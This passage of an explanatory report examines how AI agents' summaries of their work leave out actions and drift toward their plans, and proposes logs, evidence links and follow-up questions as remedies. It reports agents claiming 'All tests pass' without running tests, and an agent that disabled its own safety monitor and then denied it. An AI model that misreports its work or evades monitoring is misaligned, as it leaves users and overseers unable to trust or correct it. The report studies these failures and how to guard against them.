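Divergence = 1 − (planned steps found in the log in the planned order ÷ all planned steps)

Omission = 1 − (logged actions mentioned in the report ÷ all logged actions)

In cases of divergence, an agent can take other actions between the planned steps. For example, a parent might ask a coding agent to fix a small program that converts a trip's prices into dollars.

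| Step | Plan | What the agent did | Mentioned in the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the program | Read the program | No |
| 2 | Download today's exchange rate | Edited the program | Yes |
| 3 | Edit the program | Read the settings | No |
| 4 | Run the tests | Read the test file | No |
| 5 | Update the instructions | Ran the tests | Yes |

Three of the five planned steps (reading, editing and running the tests) appear in the log in the right order, so divergence is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The agent reports, "I corrected the conversion and ran the tests." That covers two of its five actions, so omission is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

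Both claims in this report are true. Leaving out the three files the agent read probably does no harm, and a report that listed everything would be as long as the log. But the parent would want to know that the agent never downloaded today's exchange rate, which the omission score leaves out because it counts only actions the agent took. A true report can therefore have a high score, and a low score doesn't mean that the report contains what the user needs.

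In the 5,115 sessions where the researchers could measure omission, agents' reports left out an average of 90.6% of their actions. Much of this follows from length, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. A model given only the report recovered about a fifth of the types of action. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a report that leaves out most actions is normal and is little indication that something went wrong.

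#### Drifting back to the plan

The researchers also measured whether a report fits the plan better than it fits the log. Suppose the agent in the example had written, "I downloaded today's rate, edited the program and ran the tests." All three claims match the plan in order, but only two match the log. Their "repair index" is the share of claims that match the plan minus the share that match the log, which here is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

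Reports generally weren't closer to the plan than to the log, and the median index was zero across the 2,327 sessions with all three records. But the further an agent's work departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work (a correlation of 0.55). When the agent followed its plan exactly, the report was usually closer to the log. The parent is therefore most likely to be misled when the agent has changed course, which is also when an accurate report would be most useful.

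The index compares only types of action and their order, so a positive value doesn't prove that a claim is false. An agent could produce one by listing actions it did take in the order it had planned them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also point out that the pattern doesn't show intent. The model may base its summary on the plan simply because the plan is a convenient outline.

#### Why the study doesn't measure false claims

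To count false claims, the researchers checked whether the log supported each one. They used a model to judge the difficult cases, and a human coder checked 99 of its verdicts. The model and the coder agreed on only 56% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model judged 67% of the claims to be supported, compared with 36% for the coder.

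Going by the model's verdicts, 35.3% of claims lacked support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report this figure but draw no conclusion from it. The 99 claims don't give a better estimate, because the researchers chose them to cover the model's different verdicts rather than to represent all claims. An unsupported claim may still be true. One agent wrote "All tests pass" although the log contained no test run. The tests might have passed if the agent had run them, but it had no basis for saying so.

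Agents sometimes make false claims about their actions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed its own safety monitor while copying code and then told the programmer that it hadn't, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

### Better ways to explain an agent's work

An agent might tell a parent, "I booked a family room with free cancellation, the best option for your stay." Designers could help the parent judge that claim in several ways.

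| Remedy | What the parent might see | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A log beside the report | "Submitted booking form, 9:04 p.m." | The software that carries out the tool calls |
| Claims linked to evidence | "Free cancellation" opens the hotel's terms | A source outside the agent, which the agent or other software has to find |
| Follow-up questions | The agent's reply to "What did you rule out?" | The model |
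| Correcting the user's picture of the task | "Breakfast is extra here, though it was included last year" | The model's estimate of what the parent expects |

#### Logs and linked claims

A log is the best protection against a false account of an action, because the agent doesn't write it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing the log beside the agent's report and marking planned steps that never happened and unplanned actions. That would reveal the missing exchange rate in the example. But a log doesn't show why the agent chose a hotel, and most users won't read 59 entries. The log also has to be kept where the agent can't change it, since an agent that can switch off a monitor might be able to interfere with a log.

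Links can direct the user to the few entries that matter. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish claims about actions from claims about outcomes. "I ran the tests" needs a link to the tool call that ran them, while "All tests pass" needs a link to an action that checked the result. The interface could flag the second claim if no such action exists. For the hotel, a confirmation email proves that the agent made a booking, but only the terms show whether the parent can cancel it for free. However, links can't reveal what the agent left out. Evidence can also reassure users who don't examine it, as it did the people who accepted wrong answers because every claim had a screenshot.

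#### Follow-up questions

The parent can look for omissions by asking the agent questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that users could interrupt an AI's reasoning to ask whether it has considered something they know, or that the AI could ask users what they know before it makes a recommendation. They haven't tested either idea. They also point out that users may not realise they know something the AI doesn't. A parent who assumes the agent knows about the child's travel sickness won't mention it.

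The wording of a question probably matters too. Park and colleagues planted flaws in explanations and asked models to find them. When asked a general question about errors, the models found 31% of the missing steps. Giving them a list of possible types of flaw raised this to 79%, with the same rate of false alarms (20%). When asked specifically about missing steps, they found 90% but raised false alarms for half of the sound explanations. By analogy, asking an agent "What did you leave out?" may reveal more than "Are you sure?", but some of the gaps it admits to may not be real. The answer is also another self-report, so the parent would still need evidence for anything important.

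#### Explaining the difference

A parent who asks "Why not the Friday flight?" is probably making assumptions about the task. They may believe that the school holidays start on Friday, while the agent has a calendar showing lessons until 3 p.m. A description of how the agent ranked 40 flights would not help. It would help to say "Your daughter has school until 3 p.m. on Friday", because this addresses the one fact on which the parent and the agent differ. If the calendar is out of date, the parent can then correct the agent. Researchers in automated planning call this approach model reconciliation.

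In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) argue that users benefit most when an agent explains its planned steps before starting work, while they can still correct its assumptions. They cite a study in which some people waiting for an AI system to respond thought it was analysing what they had typed, while others thought it was searching for results.

But the agent must work out what the user believes before it can explain a difference. Asking adds another interruption, and if the agent guesses, it may correct a mistake the parent never made. Pointing out a gap may also not be enough. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants knew exactly which rating the AI lacked, but seeing its reasoning still made them agree with it more.

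#### Sources and roles

Jang and Sundar also consider how to explain work that involves many steps or several agents. They think ChatGPT's agent mode displays too many steps for people to review, which may discourage them from checking at all. They would keep the record but label each step with the AI's role in it. The AI is a "curator" when it selects information, a "co-author" when it helps the user write something, and a "creator" when it produces material for the public. Users would know from the label what to check. For a list of hotels, they would check the sources, and for an email to the hotel, they would check whether it says what they meant.

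They would add two other kinds of explanation. One covers uncertainty, such as a warning that the agent compared prices on only one website. The other covers coordination between agents. If three sub-agents recommend the same hotel, the parent agent may treat this as three independent opinions, even if all three relied on the same reviews. The interface should therefore show whether the sub-agents used separate sources and how they settled any disagreement.

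This argument is not backed by an experiment. Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, which gives some support to the part about sources. Role labels are riskier because, as Jang and Sundar acknowledge, people may trust a step more if a "specialist" agent carried it out. They suggest letting users choose which explanations they see and when, since too many can overwhelm people. But a parent who hides the warnings about uncertainty to save time would lose the information most likely to make them check the cancellation terms.
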